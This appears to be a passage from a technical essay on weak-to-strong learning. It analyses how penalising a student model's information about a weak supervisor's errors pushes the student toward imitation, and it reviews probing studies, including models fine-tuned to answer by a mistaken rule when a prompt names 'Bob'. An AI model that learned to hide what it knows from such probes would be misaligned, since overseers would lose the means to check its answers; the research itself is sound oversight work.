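No other output avoids the penalty. If a score is independent of E, the chance of an error must be 22.5% at every value of the score, so easy and hard inputs must be equally common at each value. The weak label can then be predicted from the score with at most 77.5% accuracy, and the loss is at least 0.769 bits.

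If the supervisor's errors are random given the input, 0.629 bits is also the best fit any student can reach. Even a student that makes perfect use of the inputs then faces the conflict, and no student can reach the lower bound of Louppe and colleagues. The best student misses it by 0.14λ bits when λ is at most 1, and by 0.14 bits when λ is larger. The conflict disappears if the input determines the supervisor's answer and the student has learned that answer completely, because all of its scores are then 0 or 1, like the imitator's.

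Louppe and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in a toy experiment with two clouds of points. One cloud is fixed and the other shifts with a hidden variable, so its points are easier to recognize at some values of the variable than at others. An ordinary classifier's scores varied with the hidden variable. Training against an adversary nearly removed this dependence, but in the first iterations the combined objective improved because the classifier became less accurate. The objective never reached the bound.

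The penalty also has a practical drawback here, because it flattens the scores a person would use to decide which weak labels to distrust.

### The answer together with the truth

If the adversary also knows the true label, it no longer has to extract the truth from the student. The penalty then measures something simple:

I(S;E|Y) = I(S;W|Y).

If Y is 0, E equals W, and if Y is 1, E equals 1 − W. So once Y is known, E and W differ only in the names of their values. Renaming values does not change entropy, which means that H(E|Y) = H(W|Y) and H(E|Y,S) = H(W|Y,S). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the identity I(E;S|Y) = I(W;S|Y).

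The student therefore pays for whatever it reveals about the weak label beyond what the truth already implies. The fit loss rewards the same information, so the conflict is strict. The fit loss is at least H(W|S), which is at least H(W|Y,S), and H(W|Y,S) equals H(W|Y) − I(S;W|Y). Substituting the identity gives

L_fit + I(S;E|Y) ≥ H(E|Y).

With the balanced supervisor, the right side is 0.722 bits. However many bits the student's fit loss falls below that, the student reveals at least that many bits about the errors. When the adversary sees only the internal state, the bound has an extra term, H(Y|Z), which lets a student avoid the conflict by losing information about the truth. That term is absent here because the adversary gets the truth from elsewhere.

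Among students that reveal nothing about the supervisor's errors, the truth-teller fits the weak labels best. If its confidence in its answer matches the supervisor's accuracy in each class, its fit loss is exactly H(E|Y), the lowest an uninformative student can reach. The truth-teller is also best when fit is measured by counting disagreements with the weak labels. Among examples with the same true label, an uninformative student's answer is independent of the weak label, so it disagrees least by always giving the more common weak label for that class. That is the true label as long as the supervisor is right on more than half of each class. An uninformative student therefore disagrees with the weak labels at least as often as the supervisor errs, which is on 20% of examples with the balanced supervisor. The truth-teller disagrees exactly that often, while the imitator never disagrees.

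The identity holds even when the classes or the errors are unbalanced. For example, if the earlier supervisor mislabels 20% of each class but only one example in ten has the true label 0, an adversary that sees only the imitator's answers gets 0.358 bits of information about the supervisor's errors. If it also sees the true labels, it gets all 0.722 bits from the imitator's answers and still gets none from the truth-teller's.

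However, this kind of access penalizes honest confidence as well as imitation. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the truthful student with graded scores reveals 0.14 bits, because its confidence carries information about the weak label beyond what the truth provides. It avoids the penalty only if its confidence is the same on easy and hard inputs.

Giving the adversary the true labels requires no extra labelling, because the adversary already needs examples that someone has checked. The trainer could also train the student directly on those labels, so the penalty is only worthwhile if it teaches the student something that carries over to unchecked examples.

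### The answer together with the weak label

The same argument with Y and W exchanged gives

I(S;E|W) = I(S;Y|W).

When the adversary sees the weak label, knowing whether that label is wrong is equivalent to knowing the true label. The objective therefore penalizes any information the student's answers give about the truth beyond what the weak label gives. A student that reports the truth reveals all 0.722 bits of this information, and a student that imitates the supervisor reveals none. The imitator also fits the weak labels perfectly, so the two terms of the objective don't conflict, since both favor imitation.

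This penalty defeats the purpose of weak-to-strong learning. If it succeeds completely, S adds no information about the truth once W is known. No rule that uses S can then beat the best rule that uses W alone, which is right on 80% of examples with the balanced supervisor. The student therefore cannot outperform its supervisor, and the performance gap recovered, the measure Burns and colleagues use, cannot be above zero.

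The fairness literature has a version of this condition too. Zhang and colleagues also give their adversary the correct label along with the prediction. The resulting condition is *equalized odds*, meaning that the prediction is independent of the protected variable among people with the same label. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) notes that equalized odds does not rule out a perfect predictor, while demographic parity does when the label is more common in one group than in the other. In that setting, the label used for training is also the correct one. With weak labels these are two variables, and the trainer has to decide which one the adversary receives. The penalty allows the imitator, which predicts the training label W perfectly, if the adversary receives W, and the truth-teller, which predicts the correct label Y perfectly, if it receives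 Y.

An adversary that reads the internal state may have the weak label even when the trainer does not supply it. If the student fits well enough that Z determines W, the information in Z splits into two parts:

I(Z;E) = I(W;E) + I(Z;Y|W).

The first part depends only on the supervisor and is zero for the balanced supervisor. The rest is the information the student has about the truth beyond the weak label. So if the student fits the weak labels well, a penalty on its internal state discourages it from keeping that information.

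### Finding mislabelled data by disagreement

People who clean datasets exploit this leak by training a model on the labels they have and checking the examples where its predictions disagree with those labels. The simplest rule in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) flags every such example and ranks the flagged examples by the probability the model assigns to the given label, lowest first, so those with the highest fit loss are at the top.

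*Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) introduces a more elaborate method of the same name, which estimates how often each true class receives each given label. It takes a model's predicted probabilities for examples outside its training data and uses their average to set a threshold for each class. An example that passes the threshold for a class other than its given label counts as a likely error. The method assumes that the chance of a particular mistake depends only on the true class. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes how the method can fail when the model's probabilities are noisy, because the true class may stay below its threshold or a wrong class may pass.

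In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) measure the disagreement between an input and its label in bits. They train one model with the input and another without it, then subtract the second model's log probability for the label from the first's. A negative value means that the model with the input gives the label a lower probability. "It is a golden hair", labelled acceptable in a dataset of grammatical judgements, gets −3.25 bits, so the model that read the sentence gave the label about a tenth of the probability that the other model did. Some of the sentences with the lowest values in that dataset were mislabelled.

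These methods depend on the model not having learned the errors, and an audit of a large document collection shows how much they miss when it has. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, which came out of litigation against American tobacco companies. They found that 11.8% of the 40,000 test pages had a wrong or doubtful label. They then tested how many of these labels eleven models, each trained on the uncorrected training labels, could have found:

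- Flagging every disagreement between model and label found between 23.5% and 38.4% of the bad labels, and between 38.3% and 53.3% of the flags were right.
- Confident learning found between 10.5% and 22.8% of them, with between 39.7% and 57.1% of its flags right.

Each model's prediction matched the label on at least 61% of the pages where the label was bad. The clearest case is letters. Reviewers relabelled 3,878 documents that had been filed as letters, and 3,253 of them were memos. A model trained on those labels learns to call some memos letters, and confident learning found only 12.3% of the bad labels in that category. Some of the matches with bad labels may come from memorization, since 35.2% of the test pages have a near-copy in the training set.

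LayoutLMv3, the model that agreed most often with the given test labels (94.8%), found the smallest share of bad labels through confident learning. By the formulas above, its flags carry about 0.02 of the 0.52 bits of information about which labels are bad. This fits the identity, since a student closer to an imitator reveals less about the label errors to an adversary that holds the weak label. But SqueezeNet agreed with the labels least often (88.7%) and still found fewer bad labels than eight of the other ten models. A weak model also disagrees with correct labels, so disagreement helps an adversary only when the student is right where the supervisor is wrong.

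### The answer together with the input

Finally, suppose the adversary sees the same input X as the student. If the student involves no randomness, its answer S and internal state Z are functions of X, so I(S;E|X) = 0 and I(Z;E|X) = 0. An adversary with unlimited computing power could work out both S and Z from X. If X also determines the truth and the supervisor's answer, this adversary can work out E without the student.

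Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the data processing inequality to show that the language model BERT's representation of a sentence holds no more information about a property such as a word's part of speech than the sentence itself does. Taken literally, this would make it pointless to ask what a model's internal state contains. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, reply that mutual information is the wrong measure for this purpose. A table that assigns each sentence a different whole number has as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's representation does, but the two are not equally useful.

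What the student contributes is computation, and measuring it takes a definition of information that depends on the observer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the predictive V-information that Belrose and colleagues later used in their work on concept erasure. Take a family V of predictors, such as all networks of a certain size. Each can predict either from an observation or from nothing, and must be free to ignore what it observes. Then

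- H_V(E|Z) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can reach on E from Z;
- H_V(E) is the lowest that any can reach from nothing;
- I_V(Z→E) = H_V(E) − H_V(E|Z) is the usable information.

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. An error adversary trained on log loss approximates H_V(E|Z), where V is the set of predictors its architecture can express. Xu and colleagues show that earlier adversarial fairness methods minimized usable information in the same way.

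Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow with computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which helps an observer with limited computing power, just as unscrambling the copy of the true label would. *Data Checklist* (2024) adds that this does not violate the data processing inequality, since processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

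Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to an observer that already has something else. Applied to the error adversary and the input, the extension reads

I_V(Z→E|X) = H_V(E|X) − H_V(E|X,Z).

A trainer can fit one adversary on the input alone and another on the input and the student together. The difference between their losses estimates how much the student adds to what the input already reveals about the errors. Hewitt and colleagues used this method on the language model RoBERTa and found that part-of-speech information that depends on context persists into much deeper layers than an earlier reading suggested. Only the part-of-speech information that can be predicted from the individual word alone fades in the later layers.

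The result for an error adversary depends on which label the adversary can work out from the input alone. The next table gives the usable bits in the student's answer for the balanced supervisor, assuming the adversary can combine two labels once it has them.

| What the adversary can work out from the input alone | Imitator | Truth-teller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither label | 0 | 0 |
| The truth on a random half of the inputs | 0.361 | 0 |
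| The truth on every input | 0.722 | 0 |
| The weak label on every input | 0 | 0.722 |
| Both labels on every input | 0 | 0 |

As the adversary gets stronger, the values in the imitator's column rise and then fall back to zero. An adversary that can judge half of the inputs finds every weak-label error in that half by comparing its judgement with the imitator's answer. A stronger adversary that can work out both the true and the weak label gains nothing from the imitator's answer. Strengthening an adversary that sees the input therefore does not always raise the penalty, and the usable information can exceed the mutual information, which is zero in every row.

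In weak-to-strong learning, we should expect the adversary to be able to work out the weak label. The supervisor is by design the less capable model, so it is often easy to simulate, and the trainer can run it directly. The true label is usually harder to predict, since the strong student is supposed to supply it. An adversary that reads the input will therefore tend to learn the weak label first, and the penalty will fall on students that know more than the supervisor, as it does when the trainer gives the adversary the weak label. This argument depends on the weak label being easier to predict than the true one, so it could fail if the supervisor's mistakes are erratic or if the truth is easy to check once someone has proposed an answer.

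The adversary's size also affects how accurately the trainer can measure the penalty. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample. The bound grows with the complexity of the family V and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A large error adversary may therefore overfit a small sample of checked examples, making the measured loss inaccurate.

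A small adversary has the opposite weakness, because the student may learn to hide information only from that family of adversaries. Xu and colleagues tested this on three datasets from the fairness literature, where the protected variables were gender, age, or both. They trained representations against one of three kinds of adversary and then attacked them with all three. The representations usually leaked least to the kind used in training. In one case, the training adversary predicted the protected variable from nearby data points, and a simple two-layer network attacking the representation scored 0.857, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A student that has driven its own error adversary back to 0.722 bits may be just as exposed to a different one, so the trainer has to test it with adversaries not used in its training.

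## Whether real students fit the supervisor's errors and keep the truth

An adversary that reads the student's internal state can find the supervisor's errors if the state predicts both the weak label and the truth on new inputs. Experiments can measure how well the state predicts each, and the first large study of weak-to-strong learning has some evidence on both.

### How much students copy

Burns and colleagues worked with pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. There were three kinds of task:

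- 22 language benchmarks with yes/no answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and whether a text is positive or negative.
- Chess puzzles, where the model has to give the best next move.
- Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. The data came from the training of ChatGPT.

After plain fine-tuning on weak labels, the performance gap recovered (the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling performance that the student closes) varied by task. On the language benchmarks, it was over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students. In chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when student and supervisor were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

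The first sign that students learn the supervisor's errors is how their accuracy changes during training. If the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels typically rose throughout. If it was much larger, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once. The student was learning to predict the supervisor's mistakes on inputs it had never seen, which is the kind of fit the adversary needs. It cannot have been memorizing individual labels, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

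Burns and colleagues measured how much this hurt performance by stopping each run when accuracy on the true labels peaked. On the language benchmarks, this recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than using held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. In reward modelling the improvement was about 5 points. They call this way of stopping "cheating" because a trainer with only weak labels cannot see the peak.

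They also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer on test inputs. With plain fine-tuning, this agreement was consistently high and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, so the students must have repeated some of its errors. But larger students agreed with their supervisors less than smaller ones, especially on the examples that the supervisor got wrong. The trend also held when they measured log loss instead of accuracy. This result surprised them because a larger model has more capacity to copy its supervisor. They suggest that pretrained models may have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when the fine-tuning data is limited.

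So the premise that the student fits the supervisor's errors holds only partly in these experiments, and less so for stronger students. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if their pretraining data comes from people, whereas these students had no pretraining in imitating small language models. Human supervisors' errors may therefore be much easier for a student to copy, which would make the conflict stronger than these results suggest.

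### Corrected errors and new errors

On yes/no tasks, some bookkeeping shows what agreement figures imply. Let c be the share of examples on which the supervisor is wrong and the student right (corrected errors), and n the share on which the supervisor is right and the student wrong (new errors). The student's gain in accuracy over its supervisor is

g = c − n.

When two yes/no answers differ, exactly one is right. The student therefore disagrees with the weak labels on a share d = c + n of the examples, where c is the share on which it corrects the label and n is the share on which it makes a new error. Its accuracy gain over the labels is g = c − n, so d = g + 2n. Since n cannot be negative, the student must disagree with at least a share g of the weak labels to gain g in accuracy.

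The table shows some students of the balanced supervisor.

| Student | Corrected errors | New errors | Accuracy | Disagreement with weak labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitator | 0% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Corrects half of the errors | 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Corrects more, but adds errors | 15% | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| Truth-teller | 20% | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Reverses a random tenth of the weak labels | 2% | 8% | 74% | 10% |

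These quantities make two of the findings on agreement more precise. After plain fine-tuning, agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. In that case d is smaller than the supervisor's error rate p, so the student copies more errors (p − c) than it adds (n). The second finding concerns students whose accuracy is higher than their agreement with the weak labels, which happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of the supervisor's errors. Both measures count the examples where student and supervisor are right, but accuracy also counts corrected errors, while agreement also counts copied ones.

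In a handful of settings, Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with the supervisor less, mainly on its mistakes, after they added an auxiliary confidence loss. This loss trains the student on a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, which ends up with a weight of 75% for the largest students. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovered gap on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. No adversary was involved, and the loss reduced the penalty for departing from labels that the student disagreed with.

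The fit loss in bits is at least d, the share of weak labels that the student's answers differ from, and therefore at least g, its gain in accuracy. A student that is 10 points more accurate than its supervisor has a fit loss of at least 0.1 bits, whatever its confidence. This loss weakens the conflict because it lowers the minimum information about the errors that the student's internal state must contain. Suppose the student in the table that corrects half of the errors is 90% confident in every answer. Its fit loss is 0.469 bits. If its internal state also determines the truth, the earlier inequality implies that the state contains at least 0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits about the errors, compared with all 0.722 for a student with a perfect fit. For a student that always gives the true answer with 80% confidence, the minimum is zero.

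A successful student's answer is not enough for the decoding bound to guarantee the adversary anything either. As a guess at the truth, it is wrong on a share p − g of the examples. The bound also requires the adversary to recover the weak label with an error rate below g, but the student's answer disagrees with the weak label at least that often. The adversary therefore has to find the weak label elsewhere in the internal state, for example in a layer that still encodes the supervisor's answer when the student's final answer is different. Agreement figures do not show whether such a trace exists.

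### Which errors a student inherits

The share of errors that students copy varies a lot, and several theoretical papers try to explain what it depends on. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the gain to the *misfit*, which is the student's remaining error on the weak labels. They show that

student's error on the truth ≤ supervisor's error on the truth − misfit.

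The student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount by which it fails to fit the weak labels. The calculation above also shows that the gain in accuracy can never exceed the disagreement.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

1. The target is a number, and squared error measures every distance.
2. The functions the student can learn form a convex set, so the average of any two of them is also one it can learn. This holds if fine-tuning changes only the last linear layer.
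3. The true function is in that set.
4. The student finds the exact best fit to the weak labels over all inputs.

In the proof, each function is a point, and the average squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between them. The student is the point in the convex set closest to the supervisor, and the truth is also in the set. The angle at the student between the supervisor and the truth is at least 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the supervisor. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

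For example, suppose the supervisor's error is the sum of two uncorrelated patterns with average squares of 9 and 16, so its squared error is 25. The student's last layer can represent the first pattern but nothing resembling the second. The best-fitting student therefore copies only the first pattern, which gives it a squared error of 9. Its misfit to the supervisor is 16, exactly equal to the reduction in error.

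The result still holds, with extra error terms, if the third and fourth assumptions are only approximately true. Those terms shrink as the student's set of functions gets closer to the truth and as the number of weak labels grows. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

If the theorem applies, part of the supervisor's error never enters the student's output, so a penalty on the output does not need to remove it. Only the last layer is trained, so the weak labels do not change the representation below it. An adversary that reads this frozen representation can extract as much information about the errors after training as before, and a penalty based on that adversary adds a constant that training the last layer cannot reduce. Under the theorem, the penalty on the output could still conflict with fitting the part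 of the error that the student can represent.

Misfit may not measure the student's gain over the supervisor if the student cannot represent the truth. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs, weak labels and students. In both, the truth contains a component that the student cannot represent, so the student drops it from the supervisor's predictions, and the misfit is 1. In one world the supervisor had that component right, and dropping it makes the student's squared error 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the other the supervisor had its sign wrong, and dropping it makes the student's squared error 3 lower. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds, so a trainer needs some checked labels to find out how much error a student has inherited.

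Yes/no tasks lack this geometry, and the last row of the table shows a misfit that makes the student worse. For classification, Lang and colleagues instead require that copying the supervisor's mistakes worsens the student's overall fit to the weak labels. They give each input a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and assume that the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. They also assume *expansion*, meaning roughly that any sizeable group of mislabelled inputs has many correctly labelled neighbours. A student that copies a mistake then also gets many of those neighbours wrong, so it disagrees with their correct weak labels.

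Suppose the inputs come in groups of five paraphrases and the student has to give all five the same answer. If the supervisor mislabels one text in every group, the best-fitting student answers correctly, because the right answer disagrees with one weak label per group and the wrong answer disagrees with four. An error penalty would not penalise this student. If the supervisor instead mislabels every text in one group out of five and labels the rest correctly, its error rate is still 20%, but the best-fitting student copies every error and has a fit loss of zero. Any conflict then depends on whether the student also keeps the truth.

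The student's features matter as much as the supervisor's errors. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the supervisor is a pair of rules that label a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that counts words can fit these labels perfectly by learning the two rules, and it then does no better than the rules. A linear classifier on a pretrained sentence model improves on the rules, on the reviews they label and on those they don't. Lang and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough to test for expansion, and their experiments, which they describe as limited in scope, suggest that it holds on real data.

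Lang's and Charikar's students cannot copy their supervisors, whereas other students would if they trained for longer. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies two-layer networks with a random, fixed first layer. The supervisor's errors come only from its limited number of neurons, while the student is infinitely wide. The student learns different components of the supervisor's predictions at different speeds. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−ψt) of a component with speed ψ. At t = 5, that is 99% of a component with speed 1 but only 5% of a component with speed 0.01. If the truth is in the fast components and much of the error is in the slow ones, a student that stops training in time learns the truth with little of the error.

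A student that never stops training reproduces the supervisor exactly. This resembles the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues saw during training, although the model is far simpler than theirs. Oliveira and Paquette also find that stopping can only help so much. In units where a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.01. For the simplest targets, a well-chosen stopping time achieves this order of improvement, under an assumption about the random features. Their simulations support this assumption. If the target has several components, they may need incompatible stopping times.

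Limited data can have the same effect as limited time. Zeinalpour and Najafi found that a student beats a supervisor of equal capacity only with an intermediate number of weak labels. They cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found the upper half of this pattern in trained language models. As the supervisor provided more labels, the student's gain eventually fell toward zero, even though the student was much larger. Collecting more weak labels to get a better student may therefore also make the conflict worse.

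Whether the student inherits the supervisor's errors also depends on where they come from. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear regression where both models learn by stochastic gradient descent (small updates, one random example at a time). The student filters out noise left over from the supervisor's own training and approaches the solution the supervisor would have reached without it. The student still inherits errors caused by features the supervisor lacks, because they are part of that solution. Oliveira and Paquette's supervisor errs only because it is too small, yet their student avoids most of its errors by stopping before it learns the components that contain them.

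In one model from *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025), the student improves by learning the task's easy features from the supervisor and using its own broader pretraining to learn hard features that the supervisor cannot capture. Trainers can also discard doubtful weak labels before the student learns from them, as *Trust Functions* (2026) does.

In all of these models, the student learns the supervisor's errors when they are systematic and easy for it to represent, and when it has enough data and training time. Human errors may well be systematic and easy to represent, because people often make the same mistake on similar inputs, and the human text used to pretrain a model contains many of those mistakes.

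### Whether the truth stays readable

Burns and colleagues used linear probes on the last layer before the output to test how well the truth can be read from a student's state, on a subset of their language benchmarks. A probe trained with true labels on the model before fine-tuning was right 72% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. When they fine-tuned the model only on weak labels and then trained a probe on its state with true labels, the probe reached 78%, which closes 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

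Fine-tuning on partly wrong labels made the truth easier to read from the last layer. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of students fine-tuned on weak labels, so that layer contained information about the truth that the answers did not use. Burns and colleagues point to similar results from research on misleading cues in training data, which can badly bias a model's outputs while its internal state still represents the intended concept well.

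A truth probe with 78% accuracy is of limited use to an error adversary. With the balanced supervisor, an adversary that recovers the weak label perfectly and flags every mismatch with the probe is wrong 22% of the time, slightly more often than one that never flags anything. The flags still carry about 0.16 of the 0.722 bits if the probe's mistakes are unrelated to the supervisor's, and less if both tend to err on the same examples, which seems likely. A better adversary than a linear probe may extract more, so these figures don't set an upper limit on the conflict.

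One objection to these figures is that the models had probably read many similar questions, with human answers, during pretraining. A future model's knowledge of things that people cannot judge might be much harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues tried to address this with image models that had learned only from unlabelled pictures. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test images. A linear classifier trained on AlexNet's labels, on top of the larger of the two image models, scored 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it was trained on true labels. The student therefore recovered 41.5% of the gap, which shows that a student can have usable knowledge of the truth without having seen a label in pretraining.

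Average accuracy doesn't measure whether the truth is readable on the examples where the student answers wrongly, which is what matters most to an adversary. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built models to study those examples. They wrote 12 sets of yes/no questions, each with correct labels and a second set from a plausible but mistaken rule. Under the mistaken rule for sums, a result counts as correct only if its first digit is one too high. Under the one for whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the answer is yes if the city's longitude is positive. They fine-tuned eight base models on each set, 96 models in all, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and by the mistaken rule when it contained Bob.

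They then trained linear probes on the models' internal states and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Last-layer probes trained with correct labels scored 0.862 on Bob's prompts and 0.867 on Alice's. Fine-tuning a model to give wrong answers had barely affected how well a probe could identify the right ones.

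In a harder test, Mallen and colleagues trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53 on the hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels scored 0.87 on Alice's, so the method closed about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. On the questions where Bob's label is wrong, and so differs from Alice's, probes trained on Alice's prompts mostly still gave Alice's labels. Probes trained on Bob's labels also did not simply follow the model's answers when applied to Alice's prompts. The models therefore seem to represent both the truth and the mistaken rule whichever one they are using, much like the student that keeps both labels.

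Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth regardless of the model's answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the answer instead. An adversary that reads only the last few layers might therefore find less information, and a trainer who penalizes only those layers might leave the truth and the mistaken rule intact in earlier layers.

Mallen and colleagues also built a detector that comes close to being an error adversary. Without using any labelled errors, it measures how far the probe outputs from all layers on a question lie from those typical of Alice's easy questions. On average, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95, and it was nearly perfect on most of the datasets where the two names led to clearly different behaviour. But it detects contexts in which the model follows the mistaken rule, not the individual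 questions on which that rule gives a wrong answer, and weak labels seldom come with a name in the prompt that signals errors.

The main weakness of this evidence is that half of the fine-tuning examples had correct labels, so training rewarded these models for keeping the truth. A student that sees only weak labels gets no such reward. The students of Burns and colleagues are closer to that situation, but their probe accuracy is an average over all examples, including the many that the supervisor got right. Some of the results also depend on the training method and the wording of the prompts. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of a small set of added ones, the average recovered gap fell slightly, from 0.56 to 0.53. When they varied the prompt wording for one model, it fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

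Model size affects the two premises in opposite ways. In the quirky models, the truth became easier to recover from Bob's hard questions as the base model became more capable. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors. An adversary may therefore find the truth easier to recover from a more capable student but the weak label harder, and these experiments do not settle which effect is larger. Neither team trained a student against an error adversary, so nothing in training pushed the models to hide either label. The results bear on how much conflict exists at the start of such training, but not on how a student would respond to the penalty.

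## Which solutions the combined objective favours

The student can raise the adversary's loss by discarding information about the weak label, discarding information about the truth, or keeping both and hiding at least one from the adversary. Nothing can be hidden from an ideal adversary, and with one we can work out exactly which student the combined objective prefers. The ideal case comes first, followed by experiments on removing information by adversarial training, because real adversaries are not ideal.

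### The game between student and adversary

Louppe and colleagues wrote their method for any unwanted influence on the data. With the error indicator E in that role, each round of Louppe and colleagues' algorithm has two stages:

1. Hold the student fixed. Draw a small random batch of examples, run the student on them, and adjust the adversary by one gradient step so that it gives a higher probability to the correct value of E. Repeat this K times with fresh batches.
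2. Hold the adversary fixed. Draw another batch and adjust the student by one gradient step so that L_fit − λ · L_adv goes down.

The game behind the algorithm is sequential. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) describes a similar objective as a game in which the representation is chosen first and the adversary is then chosen in response. In this game the student has to do well against the best possible adversary, whereas in the algorithm it is trained against the adversary that the last K steps produced.

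Proposition 1 of Louppe and colleagues covers the sequential game with λ = 1 and follows from the bound described earlier. A student that reaches the value H(W|X) − H(E) is both an optimal classifier and independent of E, because reaching that value requires each term of the objective to be at its own limit. Louppe and colleagues conclude that the adversarial term selects, among the optimal classifiers, one that is also independent of E.

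Often no such solution exists. Louppe and colleagues note that several solutions can then be equally good, because a gain in accuracy exactly offsets a loss of independence. They leave open how best to choose among them.

Their toy experiment with two clouds of points started from a classifier already trained without an adversary. The classifier's accuracy dropped at first, then partly recovered as the adversary's loss approached the entropy of the hidden variable.

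In their physics experiment, Louppe and colleagues chose λ using a measure outside the training objective. The classifier had to tell jets (sprays of particles) produced by a particular heavy particle apart from the ordinary jets that are common in colliders. The hidden variable was whether other proton collisions, 50 on average, had added particles to the picture, and they penalized dependence on it only among the ordinary jets. They trained on 150,000 examples and tested on 5 million. They measured how strong the evidence for a new particle would be if it were based on the classifier's selections, allowing for uncertainty about the extra collisions. This measure peaked at 7 without an adversary and reached about 7.8 with λ = 10. With λ = 500 it peaked lower, because the network gave up too much accuracy for independence.

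So an adversary can improve the result that the trainer cares about, even if it makes the fit somewhat worse. But Louppe and colleagues could find the best λ only because they could compute that result on data with known classes. For weak labels, the corresponding measure is accuracy against the true labels.

### Four students and an ideal adversary

Take the balanced supervisor and an ideal adversary that reads the student's internal state Z. Suppose also that the input determines both labels and that the student's output layer uses Z as well as possible, so that the fit loss equals H(W|Z). The objective is then

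H(W|Z) − λ · H(E|Z).

The table gives the combined objective's value for the three earlier students and for a *constant* student, whose state is the same for every input. Lower values are better.

| Student | H(W\|Z) | H(E\|Z) | Objective, λ = 0.5 | Objective, λ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitator | 0 | 0.722 | −0.361 | −1.444 |
| Truth-teller | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.361 | −0.722 |
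| Constant | 1 | 0.722 | 0.639 | −0.444 |

The imitator minimises the combined objective for every positive λ, because it has the lowest possible fit loss and leaves the adversary with the highest possible loss. Any other student that minimises it must have a state Z that determines W and is independent of E. The information Z carries about E is then I(W;E) + I(Z;Y|W), and independence makes this sum zero. Since I(W;E) is zero here, I(Z;Y|W) must be zero too. Every optimal student is therefore an imitator, in that its state carries no information about the truth beyond what the weak label provides.

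At λ = 0, the imitator and the student that keeps both labels are tied. Any positive λ breaks the tie in favour of the imitator. The adversarial term therefore selects the optimal classifier that is independent of E, as Louppe and colleagues describe, but that classifier is the imitator, which the trainer wanted to avoid.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot a representation's information about the target on the horizontal axis and its information about the attribute to be hidden on the vertical axis. The ideal corner has full information about the target and none about the attribute, but they warn that in general there may be no representation that reaches it. The constant student is at the origin, with no information about either. With W as the target and E as the attribute, the imitator is at the ideal corner.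 The truth-teller also has no information about E, but it has only 0.278 bits of information about W, out of a possible 1.

The objective favours the imitator from the first step as well as at the end. Suppose a student keeps both labels, then drops one of them on a small fraction δ of the examples and marks where it did so. The adversary's loss rises by 0.722δ whichever label is dropped. If the student drops the truth, the fit loss stays the same, so the objective falls by 0.722λδ. If it drops the weak label, the fit loss also rises by 0.722δ, so the objective changes by 0.722(1 − λ)δ. Dropping the truth is therefore better by 0.722δ at any penalty weight λ.

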